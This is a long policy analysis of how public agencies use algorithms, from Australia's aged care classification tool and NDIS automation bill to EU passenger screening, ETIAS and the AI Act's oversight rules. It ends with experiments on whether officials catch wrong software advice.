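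Delegates are in much the same position. The Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *My Aged Care Assessor Portal User Guide 10* (2026) describes clinical delegates as able to approve every classification level. For ongoing home support, this can only mean approving the level the algorithm produced.

Suppose Rosa Dekker's mother, Anna, is 84 and lives alone in Adelaide. She can dress, cook and walk to the shops, but about once a week she leaves the house at night and a neighbour has to bring her home. The assessor spends an hour with her, hears about this from the neighbour and concludes that she needs level 5. If the tool gives the night-time wandering little weight, it may return level 3. The assessor can describe the wandering in her notes and still help prepare the support plan, but the plan has to fit a level 3 budget.

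Anna has had a better conversation than most people in her position get, with a trained assessor who listened, understood the problem and wrote it down. But as a hearing, the conversation can affect her funding only through the answers that the algorithm uses. The algorithm determines her funding from those answers, and the assessor's own conclusion about Anna doesn't count at that stage.

In February 2026, aged care minister Sam Rae defended the system by pointing out that the algorithm relies on assessors to document their advice first (Egan 2026, *Aged Care Minister responds to concerns over Integrated Assessment Tool algorithm*). This is a fair point, because an assessor who misses Anna's memory problems can do her a lot of harm. But careful assessment does not help when the assessor has recorded everything correctly and the result is still wrong.

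The restriction may also tempt assessors to change the answers. An assessor who thinks Anna needs level 5 could record that she cannot cook. That would be an override too, but without a stated reason, and it would put false information into the data the department uses to refine the algorithm.

### Reasons for a fixed result

The department's main argument is that people with similar needs should receive the same funding wherever they live and whoever assesses them. The argument is strong because discretion tends to favour people who know how to ask for it. If assessors could adjust results, Anna might get level 5 because her daughter argued well, while a man with the same needs and no family stayed at level 3.

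Overrides would probably also cost money, since few people ask for less support. More than 390,000 people were receiving ongoing packages by June 2026, according to Head Topics' *Senate Report Calls for Human Override of Support at Home Algorithms*. If assessors raised 5 per cent of them by one level, budgets would grow by roughly A$100 million to A$390 million a year. Over 106,000 others were still waiting for their approved level of help, and higher funding for one person may mean a longer wait for another. Many assessors also work for outside organisations, which the department awarded A$1.5 billion in five-year contracts, according to the national audit office's page *Aged Care Single Assessment System*. Letting their staff set funding levels would give these contractors considerable control over public spending.

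The shortage of money is less clear-cut than this suggests. The MP Rebekha Sharkie told Parliament that the government spent A$1.4 billion less on aged care in the last financial year than it had planned. Rae blamed providers' limited capacity, but an industry body thought providers could have served 30,000 more people. If Rae is right, giving someone a higher classification would still use hours of care that somebody else needs, so care would still have to be rationed, though not for lack of money.

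Equal treatment also depends on consistent assessments, because if two assessors record the same person differently, the algorithm will treat that person as two different cases. UA.News' *Australian ombudsman calls elderly care algorithm unfair* reports that the Commonwealth Ombudsman found the department had not checked whether all assessors held the required clinical qualifications. If the algorithm underestimates dementia, it will do so consistently.

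The government's reasons justify strict limits on overrides more than they justify a ban. The rules could require a second clinician to approve each change, and the department could compare override rates between organisations. That would control costs and favouritism fairly well, and the reasons recorded for each override would show where the algorithm was going wrong.

### What is known about errors

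Nobody has published a reliable figure for how often the tool gets the level wrong. In a report of 26 October 2026, the Ombudsman called the department's administration of the system unreasonable, but did not test the algorithm's clinical results or measure an error rate (EconoTimes, *Commonwealth Ombudsman Urges Human Override for Aged-Care Decisions*, 2026).

The department often cites a 2023 trial that collected 22,002 assessments. Taylor Fry, a consultancy, reviewed the trial data but not the models the department built from it. The firm thought it prudent to run a classification system for a while without letting it directly affect funding. An important consideration in its opinion was that a human might still make the final funding decision, and it did not examine whether the system was good enough without one. The trial is therefore weak support for removing the override.

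The data were also sparse in places. Assessors used two incontinence scales and a depression scale for under 3 per cent of participants each, or fewer than about 660 people, probably because few people met the criteria. More worryingly for someone like Anna, assessors rarely used the cognitive tests in the first half of the trial, until the department reminded them. The department has since used more than 200,000 assessments from 2024–25 to adjust the algorithm, which may have filled some of these gaps. The Ombudsman objected that the trials and consultations concerned earlier versions of the tool and earlier legislation. Rintoul's *Health officials reveal no audit on algorithm which assesses older Aussies* reports that officials have acknowledged they did not consult anyone on the final algorithm.

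More data of the same kind would not show whether the tool leads to good care. The Hindustan Times article explains that the best way to validate such a tool is to check whether people at each level do well with the services they receive. Instead, experts used people's answers to estimate the support those people would need, and no public evidence shows that these estimates led to good care. The article also argues that errors in the 11 tests compound when the tool combines the results. That is possible, but random errors can partly cancel out. Errors in the same direction, such as a tendency to miss safety risks, are more dangerous.

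Complaints are a poor substitute for validation. iTnews' *Feds move to regulate automated decision-making* reports that a Senate inquiry heard the department had received 834 requests for internal review. That is probably about one request per hundred assessments, if assessments continued at the 2024–25 pace. The low rate could mean that most results are right, or that people cannot tell whether theirs is wrong. Social Mag's *Aide à domicile* (2026) recounts that one family told the Ombudsman their mother, who has a progressive neurological disease, faced a wait of ten to eleven months. A second algorithm sets each person's priority, and staff cannot replace its result either.

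The Ombudsman called the tool a "technological black box", although a departmental official had written in October 2025 that it was not a black box model and that independent experts could examine it. Both can be true, because regression equations are easy to inspect once somebody publishes them. The department released information on the classification algorithm on 6 October 2026, but the Ombudsman was not yet sure that outsiders could use this information to reproduce a result.

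### Rerun, correct or replace

A person who disagrees with their classification has 28 days from receiving the notice to ask the department to reconsider it. If staff find an error in the assessment, a delegate must request a correction within 42 days of the decision. The usefulness of either route depends on what the reviewer is allowed to do. In Anna's case, the reviewer might run the same answers through the algorithm again, correct the answers before rerunning it, or replace the level.

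| What went wrong | Rerun the calculation | Correct the answers and rerun | Replace the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| The system used an outdated version of the algorithm | Helps | Helps | Helps |
| The assessor forgot to enter two falls | No effect | Helps | Helps |
| The answers are right, but the algorithm gives too little weight to wandering at night | No effect | No effect | Helps |

Correcting the answers is a remedy, and it may be enough for many people. But a reviewer who accepts the department's reading of section 81-10 is probably as bound by the result as the assessor was. The review would then fail Anna when she most needs it, which is when everyone agrees on the facts but a clinician disagrees with the level. Changing the reviewer or allowing more time would not solve this.

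The government has responded with narrower ways to correct results. Since July 2026, assessors have been able to refer mistaken results to the department, but according to Kate Chaney MP, only if the result is "clearly incorrect". Anna's result might not qualify, because her answers can support level 3. The Ombudsman doubted that referral was enough and recommended legislation to let delegates substitute their own decision when a result is clinically inappropriate or against the person's best interests. The department only "noted" this recommendation. It expects to open a review route for exceptional circumstances in January 2027, and an independent review of both algorithms is due in the first half of that year.

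The Senate has gone further by passing a bill under which classification tools "must operate to support, not replace" assessors' professional judgement, but as of July the lower house had not passed it. According to HelloCare (2026), the bill would also require notices to explain how the tool was used and let people assessed since November 2025 seek a new assessment. In November, a Senate committee was still asking for human intervention at the point of assessment. Such intervention would suit Anna better than a review, because the assessor who has met her could correct the level before she has to live on the wrong budget.

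### The disability insurance bill

The National Disability Insurance Scheme (NDIS) funds support for people with permanent and significant disability. In May 2026 the government introduced a bill mainly to reduce fraud and slow the growth of the scheme, which pays out more than A$50 billion a year. Schedule 3 of the bill would also allow automated decisions, with "protections and requirements" on how the agency automates them (Parliament of Australia, *Revised Explanatory Memorandum*, 2026).

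The bill would let computers make "evaluative determinations", which the explanatory memorandum, as quoted by iTnews, defines as exercising a discretion, making an evaluative judgement or forming a state of mind. Many statutes let an official act only if the official is in a particular state of mind, such as being "satisfied" of something. Under the bill, a program's output could replace that state of mind. This avoids the requirement for a human mental process that defeated Pintarich, but no person would have to be satisfied. The bill's approach is nearly the opposite of German law, which does not allow full automation of discretionary decisions.

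The government gives more modest examples, such as processing claims and payments, in the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *Changes to the NDIS Amendment (Securing the NDIS for Future Generations) Bill* (2026). Automating those tasks makes sense, because a program can check a routine invoice against a price limit faster than a person and about as well. But the power is much broader than these examples. Edward Santow, a former human rights commissioner, and Sarah Sacher, writing for the University of Technology Sydney (UTS, 2026), warned that software could decide a person's support needs and access to funding. The scheme is already moving towards tools that generate budgets after a needs assessment, according to Healthed's *First Robodebt, now NDIS & aged care*. Such a tool could extend the aged care arrangement to people with disability.

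Santow and Sacher also criticised how the bill would handle reviews of automated decisions. A more senior officer normally carries out the internal review of an important NDIS decision. In the version of the bill they examined in June, automated decisions would lose this review, and the agency's chief executive could intervene instead. That power would be useful if it let the chief executive replace a result, which an aged care reviewer apparently cannot do. But the chief executive would choose when to intervene, whereas a participant can insist on an internal review. Santow and Sacher note that similar powers over visas are used only in highly exceptional cases.

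One amendment in July added a safeguard by requiring the chief executive to publish details of certain automated arrangements at least seven days before they start. A week gives disability organisations time to read about a new system, but hardly enough to test it or persuade the agency to change it. The automation schedule would take effect seven days after the bill received royal assent. Other parts of the bill start months later so that the agency can upgrade its computer systems and train staff.

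An independent review of the whole package, due to begin in October 2027, must consider how the package affects people's review and appeal rights. The review could find problems with automated decisions, but only after those problems had affected people.

The House of Representatives amended the bill on 1 July, after a Senate committee's interim report, according to the *NDIS Reforms Senate Inquiry Supplementary Submission* (2026) by AFDO, a federation of disability organisations. The government moved further amendments in the Senate on 18 August, which the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing lists in *Final changes to the NDIS Amendment (Securing the NDIS for Future Generations)* (2026). By 7 September, Kate Chaney MP's *Push for path to appeal computer-determined health care* (2026) was referring to the scheme's changes as if Parliament had passed them, but it gives no date for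 a final vote.

### General rules for federal agencies

The Office of Parliamentary Counsel's *Instructor Guidance Note—Automated decision making* (2026) already guides federal departments that want such laws drafted. Almost all of its guidance covers steps taken before a system is used. A computer system may make a decision under legislation only if Parliament has expressly authorised it. Departments should seek advice from the Attorney-General's Department before automating discretion or evaluative judgement, partly because a program that applies fixed criteria inflexibly may fetter the discretion. The law should also name a person or office with ultimate responsibility, usually by treating the computer's decisions as theirs.

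The guidance covers the period after a decision mostly with questions. One is whether a person's decision that replaces the computer's can itself go to merits review, in which a reviewer reconsiders the facts as well as the law. This is a good question to ask about the disability bill, but departments can answer it as they like. The guidance calls for transparency and safeguards without specifying them, and it is not official policy. It also has no rule for what happens during a case, so a department could follow it and still design a system like the one that assessed Anna.

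Chaney's private member's bill of September 2026 covers all these stages. Before a case begins, a public register under the Ombudsman would show which systems agencies use. At least 23 agencies use automated decision-making, but only four explicitly disclosed it on their websites. During a case, a human could override high-risk decisions if the agency arranges its work to allow it. Afterwards, people would learn that automation had determined their outcome and would have a right to review.

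The government is unlikely to support Chaney's bill because the Attorney-General is still developing the framework that the Robodebt inquiry recommended. In September 2026 a spokesperson said consultations were continuing. The framework's stated aim is fair, accurate and transparent decision-making, but the government has not decided which safeguards would apply before a system is used, during a case or after a decision.

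Even with a general right to an override, an official could not choose another level if rules like section 81-10 allow only one lawful level for a given set of answers. Parliament could solve this by providing that the override applies despite any criteria in the Rules, and by stating what the official should consider instead.

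## EU passenger screening and the AI Act: human checks placed inside the procedure

Australian aged care assessors meet the person but cannot change the funding level that the algorithm sets. By contrast, under the EU's rules on airline passengers, software may pick out a passenger, but a person must review the match before the police can act on it. The EU's AI Act requires human oversight of many more systems, though it exempts some tools that only help to prepare a case.

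### From booking data to a police measure

When someone books a flight, the airline creates a passenger name record (PNR) with details such as the itinerary, payment method and baggage. Under a 2016 EU directive, airlines send these records to a national passenger information unit, which screens them for signs of terrorism and serious crime. The unit's software checks each record against databases of wanted people and objects. It also checks the record against criteria staff set in advance, such as a combination of route and payment method that drug couriers often use.

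The Ligue des droits humains, a Belgian human rights organisation, challenged Belgium's version of these rules. In *Ligue des droits humains* (2022), the EU Court of Justice upheld the directive but read it so restrictively that one commentary is titled *A Directive altered beyond recognition*.

The directive already required staff to review every match individually "by non-automated means", as European Law Blog's *Repairing the EU Passenger Name Record Directive* explains. The court clarified that member states must give reviewers clear, objective criteria for checking whether a match is valid, and that the unit may not pass on a match if the review produces no reasonable suspicion. It also clarified that when the police receive a match, they may not take an adverse decision on the automated result alone and must give preference to the reviewer's conclusion over the computer's. Two sets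 of officials therefore assess a match before any measure is taken against the passenger, and either can stop the process.

The court also limited the software that units may use. It held that the directive's requirement of "pre-determined" criteria rules out self-learning systems that can change the criteria or their weights without human intervention. It reasoned that such systems can be so opaque that nobody could explain why a passenger had matched. The individual review might then serve no purpose, and the passenger could not effectively challenge the result in court.

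The ruling concerns the assessment of passengers, so EU Reporter's summary of it as a ban on machine learning in collecting passenger data is too broad. Its wording also does not clearly cover a model that developers train once and then freeze. A simple decision tree, like those that sort Canadian visa applications, might well be acceptable because staff can read its rules and approve them before use. The court's point about opacity would still apply almost fully to a neural network, even a frozen one.

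Passengers often do not know that they matched the screening criteria. The court held that they must be able to decide "with full knowledge of the relevant facts" whether to go to court. They need not see the criteria during the administrative procedure, but they must be able to understand how the criteria and the program work. If they sue, the judge must be able to examine the criteria, and so must the passenger unless state security prevents it. According to a commentary in Verfassungsblog (2023), these requirements seem to imply a duty to notify people of verified matches, which neither the directive nor most national laws expressly contain. Without notification, a passenger whom border guards question at every airport may never learn that a booking pattern is the reason.

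### Why most matches are wrong

The court had figures showing that in 2018 and 2019, individual review found at least five out of six people the software identified to be false matches. The software may still have been fairly accurate, because even a fairly accurate tool produces mostly false matches when very few people in a group are genuine cases.

Suppose a tool screens 10,000 people, of whom 100 are genuine cases. It finds 90 per cent of them and wrongly flags 5 per cent of everyone else.

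| | Genuine cases | Everyone else | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 90 | 495 | 585 |
| Not flagged | 10 | 9,405 | 9,415 |

Of the 585 people flagged, 495 are false matches, or about 85 per cent. If the group contained only 10 genuine cases, the tool would find nine of them and wrongly flag about 500 people, so 98 per cent of the matches would be false. Even with 100 genuine cases and a false-match rate of only 1 per cent, the tool would flag 99 people wrongly and 90 correctly, so slightly more than half of its matches would still be false.

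A reviewer who accepted every match in the table would be wrong 85 per cent of the time. The share of correct answers is a poor measure of the reviewer's work, however, because rejecting every match would be right 85 per cent of the time while clearing all 90 genuine cases. Reviewers who kept all 90 would still have to clear more than 405 of the 495 false matches before most of the remaining matches were genuine. They also can't correct the tool's failure to flag ten people, because they never receive those files.

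How hard it is to clear a match depends on how it arose. If the software has confused a passenger with a wanted person of the same name, a reviewer may be able to clear the match in a minute by checking the date of birth. A match with the criteria is harder because it can be technically correct. For example, the passenger may have paid cash for that route, and the reviewer has to find out whether the reason was innocent. The booking record that produced the match probably won't show why the passenger paid cash, so the reviewer needs other information and enough time to look for it.

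The court's figure counts as false only the matches that reviewers rejected, so the real share was higher if reviewers also forwarded some innocent passengers. The Verfassungsblog commentary notes that the court treated false matches as a possible problem for proportionality but never said how many would be too many. The court knew the figure when it upheld the directive, so it apparently accepts five false matches out of six when a proper review follows.

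Michigan's fraud system had a comparable share of wrong results, but the review came only after the state had taken people's money. A passenger whom a reviewer clears before departure loses some privacy but can still board the plane.

### Three stages in the travel authorisation system

The European Travel Information and Authorisation System (ETIAS) will separate the computer's work from the officials' more explicitly. Visitors who do not need a visa will have to apply online for authorisation before a short trip to any of 30 European countries. The 2018 regulation that created ETIAS divides the procedure into three stages.

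In the first, a central computer system compares the application with EU databases. The *ETIAS Info Pack* (2026) lists databases of visa records, police and border alerts, border crossings, and criminal convictions of non-EU citizens, among others. The system also applies screening rules, which compare details such as age range, nationality, place of residence, education and occupation with indicators of security, migration or epidemic risk. If nothing matches, the system issues the authorisation without involving an official.

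If something matches, a central unit at Frontex, the EU's border agency, checks whether the data correspond to the applicant. If they don't, the unit removes the match and the system issues the authorisation. The remaining applications go to a national unit in the responsible member state for manual processing. Its officials can ask for documents or, exceptionally, an interview, and decide whether to grant or refuse the authorisation. A refusal must state its grounds, and the applicant can appeal in the member state that issued it.

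Suppose Rosa Dekker has a Canadian passport and wants to visit Rome. If the screening rules flag her, the national unit must assess her individually and may not refuse her automatically for fitting a risk indicator. She can explain her situation to a person who has the discretion to accept her explanation.

Her position is worse if another member state has entered an alert refusing her entry. The regulation then obliges the national unit to refuse her application, so the official who signs the refusal has no discretion and the alert in practice decides the outcome. The central unit's check helps if the alert concerns a different Rosa Dekker. But if the alert concerns her and should have expired last year, the official must still apply it until the country that entered it corrects it.

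ETIAS was not yet operating in early December 2026. The info pack, from February 2026, listed "ETIAS will start in 2027" among common media mistakes and gave the correct date as the last quarter of 2026. In August, Euronews' *Europe has officially delayed the roll-out of the ETIAS travel permit indefinitely* (2026) reported the delay. Commission President Ursula von der Leyen told member states in October to expect a launch in 2027, according to Kurir's *Uskoro nova pravila putovanja u Evropsku uniju!*, but the Commission had not fixed a date. Narcity's *Les Canadiens devront payer pour voyager dans 30 pays d'Europe* cites a Polish newspaper report that Poland is planning for a start between April and June.

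### The exemption for procedural and preparatory tasks

The passenger rules require a human check when there is a match. Most duties under the AI Act depend instead on whether a system is "high-risk". Annex III lists the uses that normally count as high-risk, such as assessing eligibility for essential public benefits or helping officials examine visa applications. A program that only applies fixed rules, like the Italian teacher software, may fall outside the Act altogether.

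Article 6(3) lets a provider, usually the developer, exempt a system on the Annex III list if it does not pose a significant risk of harm, including by not materially influencing the outcome of a decision. The system must meet at least one of four conditions:

- It performs a narrow procedural task.
- It improves the result of a human activity that is already complete.
- It detects patterns in past decisions, or deviations from them, and is not meant to replace or influence the completed human assessment without proper human review.
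- It performs a preparatory task for an assessment.

The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) explain how the Commission reads these conditions. It published the draft on 19 May and took comments until 23 July. Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act high risk classification 2026*, a vendor's guide, reports that the Commission plans to adopt the final version by the end of the year. The guidelines will not be binding, since only the Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but market supervisors will probably use them as a starting point.

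In the draft, the European Commission reads the exemption narrowly. A task is preparatory only if it comes before the actual assessment and has very little effect on it. A tool that shows an official the relevant statute and internal guidelines can qualify because it does not analyse the particular case, but a tool that recommends an outcome cannot. A provider also cannot exempt a system simply by requiring a human to take part. This closes a loophole that worried the Austrian data protection authority in the jobseeker case.

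The draft also prevents providers from splitting a high-risk system into harmless-looking parts. Suppose one module extracts facts, another compares them with the rules and a third writes a proposal. The Commission would assess all three together if their joint output materially influences decisions. This matters for AI agents, which can carry out a series of such steps.

A system that profiles people, for instance by evaluating their health, reliability or economic situation, cannot use the exemption. Providers do not get to judge whether a particular profile influenced the outcome. A profile already contains a judgement about the person, which the official who receives it may find hard to set aside. Excluding all profiling systems is also easier to enforce, because a supervisor does not have to measure the influence of each score.

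What counts as profiling is not always obvious. Sorting people by age for statistics need not be profiling, but using age to predict whether they will find work would be. A customs tool that rates a shipment's risk from its route and contents evaluates goods, not a person, so the Commission would not treat it as profiling. ETIAS clearly involves profiling, because its founding regulation describes the screening rules as an algorithm that enables it. If those rules meet the Act's definition of AI, they cannot be exempt.

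### A summary, a completeness check and a ranked list

Dekker's housing office, in an EU city, might consider three AI tools for allowance claims. Each would run before an official decides, so each could count as preparatory in the everyday sense.

| Tool | Version that could be exempt | Version that probably could not |
|---|---|---|
| File summary | Copies names, dates and amounts into fixed fields, with links to every document | Selects what matters and describes the claim as weak or inconsistent |
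| Completeness check | Finds an empty field and returns the form to the applicant | Judges whether the lease is convincing, or rejects the claim |
| Ranked list | Hard to construct, because ranking is itself an evaluation | Orders claimants by likelihood of error or fraud |

The completeness check is the easiest case for the exemption. The Commission gives almost the same example, a system that flags incomplete forms so that applicants can correct them. But the exemption makes sense only if Dekker can correct the form. If the tool wrongly flags a document as missing and the office closes the claim after two weeks, she loses the allowance because of a procedural task. In Missouri, applicants lost benefits in a similar way, without any AI, because they could not get through for their interviews.

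The ranked list does not qualify for the exemption, for two reasons. First, under the draft, scoring or ranking data goes beyond a narrow procedural task, as does labelling it "useful" or "less useful". Second, ranking claimants by predicted fraud profiles them, which rules out the exemption even if an official reads every file. A list sorted by filing date would avoid both problems, but a spreadsheet can produce one without AI.

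A file summary is the hardest to classify. The Act's preamble treats turning unstructured data into structured data as a narrow procedural task, which supports an exemption for a summary that fills in fixed fields. The Commission would also allow a visa tool to scan documents and file them in predefined folders, as long as it does not hide any, rank them by value or assess credibility. A free-text summary nearly always does at least one of these things, because it has to leave material out and the official might not open the documents it omits.

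If the summary leaves out the date Dekker's son moved, it has materially influenced the outcome without making a recommendation. An office could reduce the risk by requiring the official to read the lease and use the summary only to find it. But the provider has to classify the tool beforehand, according to its intended purpose, and cannot know how many officials will skip the originals. I therefore expect a cautious provider to treat free-text summaries of benefit claims as high-risk.

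The question of whether the high-risk rules apply also arises when an official pastes a file into a general chatbot. In the part of the draft on general principles, the European Commission warns that a provider cannot avoid these rules through its terms of service if its marketing promotes high-risk uses. An authority can also take on the provider's duties if it changes the purpose of a tool that is not high-risk, for instance by using a document sorter to rank cases for fraud.

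### Oversight during the case and an explanation afterwards

Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, stay alert to automation bias and interpret the output correctly. They must also be able to disregard, override or reverse the output and to stop the system. An AI tool that left officials only one possible result, as the Australian aged care algorithm does, would be hard to reconcile with this article.

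Article 26 covers the deployer, the organisation that uses the system. A housing office would have to follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system and keep its logs for at least six months. It would also have to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, and tell claimants that it uses a high-risk system to make or help make decisions about them.

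The two articles fit together reasonably well, because an official needs both a way to override the result and permission to use it. But neither article sets a minimum time per case. In the passenger example, an official with full authority and a good screen still could not investigate 585 matches properly in one afternoon. "Support" could be read to include enough staff, though an authority under pressure to save money may not read it that way.

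Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation after a deployer makes a decision based on the output of a high-risk system listed in Annex III, except systems used for critical infrastructure. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The deployer must clearly explain the system's role in handling the case and the main basis for the decision.

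This right extends to the procedural phase. Dekker could ask whether a program summarised her file or moved it down a list, and the office could not answer merely by repeating the reasons in the refusal letter. She would have the right even if an official used their own judgment to decide. The data protection right that the Court of Justice strengthened after *SCHUFA* applies to automated decisions, so it does not clearly cover her in that situation.

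An opinion article from AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme, argues that Article 86 may have little practical effect because it overlaps with the data protection right and covers only high-risk systems. The overlap seems less serious than the restriction to high-risk systems, because Article 86 adds most in cases where an official took a substantial part. If the supplier of the summary tool declares it exempt, Dekker loses both the explanation and the protection of the oversight duties, although she had no say in the classification. Supervisors can reclassify a system and fine a provider who misclassified it to avoid the rules, but only if someone notices the misclassification.

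### New dates and a shorter register entry

*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, adopted in July 2026, postponed the high-risk rules because technical standards and national supervisors were not ready. The most important dates for public authorities are now as follows.

| Rule | Date |
|---|---|
| General application of the Act, including Article 86 | 2 August 2026 |
| High-risk rules for uses listed in Annex III, including Articles 6, 14 and 26 | 2 December 2027 |
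| Deadline for high-risk systems intended for public authorities that were already on the market or in use | 2 August 2030 |
| Deadline for AI components of the EU's large-scale IT systems in service before 2 August 2027 | 31 December 2030 |

The right to an explanation in Article 86 was not postponed, so it has formally applied since August 2026. But it covers only high-risk systems, and the article that defines those systems does not apply to Annex III uses until December 2027. An authority could reasonably argue that nobody can use the right before then.

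The transitional rule for public authorities is generous. If a supplier has lawfully sold one unit of a program before December 2027, the rule also covers later units of the same model, as long as the design does not change significantly. An office could install the program in 2029 and still have until August 2030 to comply. The last row of the table applies to ETIAS, one of the large-scale systems. If ETIAS launches in spring 2027, any AI components in it would have more than three years to comply. Components that enter service after 2 August 2027 would not get that extension.

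The amendment also shortened the public record of exemptions. The Commission had proposed to abolish registration for systems that providers exempt under Article 6(3). The European Union kept registration but no longer requires the entry to include a short summary of why the provider considers the system exempt or a list of the member states where it is available. Providers must still name the condition they rely on and document their full assessment, which national authorities can request. The register entries for border and migration systems are in a section closed to the public.

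A journalist could therefore find out that a supplier calls its benefits tool "preparatory", but not why, or whether any office in the country can buy it. The housing office is in a better position because it is the buyer. The Commission encourages buyers in its draft guidelines to check the register, and the office could go further by making the full assessment a condition of purchase and publishing it before the tool processes any claims.

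## Experiments on whether officials catch software errors

The EU's AI Act calls for people who oversee a high-risk system to stay alert to automation bias, and the Austrian court expected counsellors to correct wrong jobseeker scores. Researchers have tested whether people can do this, mostly by showing them advice the researchers knew was wrong and counting how often they followed it. The results range from caseworkers who did worse than guessing to child protection staff who compensated for a fault in their software.

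### Wrong suggestions from a chatbot

Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues (*LLMs in social services*, 2026) tested 125 caseworkers at nonprofit organisations in Los Angeles who help people apply for food aid. Each answered 45 multiple-choice questions about California's rules. A control group of 31 worked alone, while the other 94 saw a chatbot's suggestion beside every question. The researchers had set the suggestions in advance so that between 53 and 100 per cent were correct.

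Caseworkers without suggestions got 49 per cent of the answers right, and those with suggestions averaged 70 per cent. To measure the effect of wrong suggestions, the researchers looked at 35 questions for which some participants had seen one. Caseworkers answered 38 per cent of these correctly on their own, 73 per cent with a correct suggestion and 18.5 per cent with a wrong one. Random guessing would have produced 20 to 25 per cent correct answers.

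The damage was worst on easy questions. Three-quarters of the control group's answers to these were right, and a wrong suggestion cut that by about two-thirds. Since a correct suggestion added only about ten percentage points, a chatbot would have to be right roughly five times out of six to be any help on easy questions. On hard questions, where caseworkers rarely knew the answer anyway, even a chatbot that was right one time in five would help slightly. (Only four of the 35 questions were easy, so the first figure is rough.)

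The chatbot that inspired the trial answered 85 per cent of the study's questions correctly. The best model scored 77 per cent in October 2026 on a different test of food-aid guidance, Vals AI's *Public Benefits Bench* (2026), so wrong suggestions are still common enough to matter.

The caseworkers' estimates of the chatbot's accuracy had almost no correlation with its real accuracy. They reported following about 70 per cent of its suggestions, so they also rejected some good advice. Even when every suggestion was correct, they got only 65 per cent of the hard questions right.

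These caseworkers advise applicants and do not decide claims. The researchers also asked them not to look anything up, and 37 per cent failed a check on whether they were reading instructions carefully. An official who specialises in food aid and can consult the manual might do better.

*Evaluating Generative AI in Benefits Administration* (Magesh, Martin and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial with eight officials who decide unemployment-benefit claims in Colorado. The officials wrote follow-up questions for a sample of 200 old claims, using a language model's drafts in some weeks but not in others. Reviewers who did not know when the model had been used found no clear difference in quality. The model saved an average of four seconds per claim, a difference that could easily be due to chance, but all eight officials called it useful. The trial did not test whether they noticed wrong suggestions.

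The trial did, however, suggest that work done in experiments may be better than ordinary work. Reviewers preferred the questions that adjudicators wrote without AI during the trial to those the office had originally sent for the same claims, by 56 per cent to 26. The participants may have been better than average, had more time, or taken more care because researchers were watching. Any of these would also help people catch errors, so an office should expect its staff to catch fewer in an ordinary week than in a trial.

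### Recruiters and lenders with a biased tool

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre studied whether human oversight prevents discrimination. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, recruited 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. Each participant chose one person from each of 12 pairs, either to hire for a task of adding up numbers or to lend money to. Participants earned more if a person they had chosen performed well or repaid more.

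One group chose without help. A second saw grades from a "generic" model that used gender and nationality, and a third saw grades from a "fair" model that did not. The researchers told participants which model they had, and warned the second group that relying on the generic model might lead them to discriminate.

Participants were just as likely to follow the generic model as the fair one. Without a model they had favoured women, but with the generic model, which gave men higher grades, they favoured men. The fair model removed the gender bias but not the nationality bias.

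Yet participants did not follow either model closely. They chose an applicant with a clearly better grade only about 55 per cent of the time, although most would have earned more by always following the advice. Gaudeul and colleagues therefore describe the main problem as algorithm aversion, the tendency to reject a program's advice even when it is better than one's own judgement. But a biased tool can still bias the decisions of people who ignore most of its advice, because a small influence in the same direction adds up over many choices.

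The participants worked in the private sector and the stakes were a few euros. They saw the same characteristics that the model used, so they had no other evidence for finding a factual mistake. The study is therefore much better evidence about bias than about factual errors such as a wrong income figure. In follow-up interviews, participants said they would put their employer's interests before their own view of fairness and wanted clearer guidance on when to override the model. The Commission's own notice, EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025), calls for more than purely human checks.

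In three earlier Dutch experiments, reported in *Decision-makers Processing of AI Algorithmic Advice*, Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2021) asked participants to make decisions about teachers' employment. Participants saw a prediction of a teacher's performance that conflicted with other evidence. The researchers told some that the prediction came from an algorithm and others that it came from a human expert. Participants did not follow the algorithm more than the expert.

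The second experiment, with 904 members of the public, also tested selective adherence, the tendency to accept advice more readily when it fits a stereotype. Participants showed this tendency with both kinds of advice. The 1,345 civil servants in the third experiment did not. The researchers suggest that civil servants had become more careful after a recent scandal in which Dutch authorities relied on a discriminatory algorithm to investigate childcare benefits. That is plausible, but the experiment could not separate the scandal's effect from other differences between civil servants and the public.

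The comparison with a human expert also limits what the first result means. Someone who accepts wrong advice from software as often as from an expert shows no special deference to machines, but still does not catch the error.

Later evidence on selective acceptance is mixed. Gaudeul and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Selten and others in which front-line officials trusted AI recommendations that confirmed their professional judgement. In the Commission's experiment, participants' own preferences affected their choices about equally with and without AI. A person who ignores the software will still appear to accept its advice whenever the two agree, so agreement alone is weak evidence of selective use.

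### Child protection staff who corrected the score

The most encouraging evidence comes from a computer fault in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where staff on a child protection hotline decide which reports of possible abuse or neglect to investigate. From August 2016 they saw a risk score from 1 to 20, but the system miscalculated some inputs, partly because database queries wrongly returned zero. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) later recalculated the scores and compared them with the ones staff had seen.

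When the screen showed a score between 11 and 15, staff investigated almost 60 per cent of the cases whose recalculated score was higher, and about 30 per cent of the others. They were apparently right to investigate the underestimated cases more often, because social workers who visited the families opened a case for more than half of those whose displayed score had been too low, compared with 15 per cent of the rest.

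Staff were worse at correcting scores that were too high. The highest-risk cases carried a flag, and staff needed a supervisor's approval not to investigate them. Staff investigated 66 per cent of all flagged cases and 57 per cent of those flagged by mistake. Below the top scores, they showed no clear tendency to correct overestimates.

"Mistaken" here means only that the score differed from the recalculated one, which could itself be wrong about the child. Some scores differed because new information had come in since the call. Most of the displayed scores were correct or nearly correct.

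In a later randomised trial of a similar tool, with a sample of 4,681, Grimon and Mills (2025, *Better Together?*) gave child protection teams in one US county access to a risk score for a random selection of families. Teams of about five people had a few minutes to discuss each report, and they consulted the score in at least 73 per cent of the decisions where it was available. Hospital admissions for injuries were 21 per cent lower among children in the selected families than in the control group, although the teams did not investigate more families overall.

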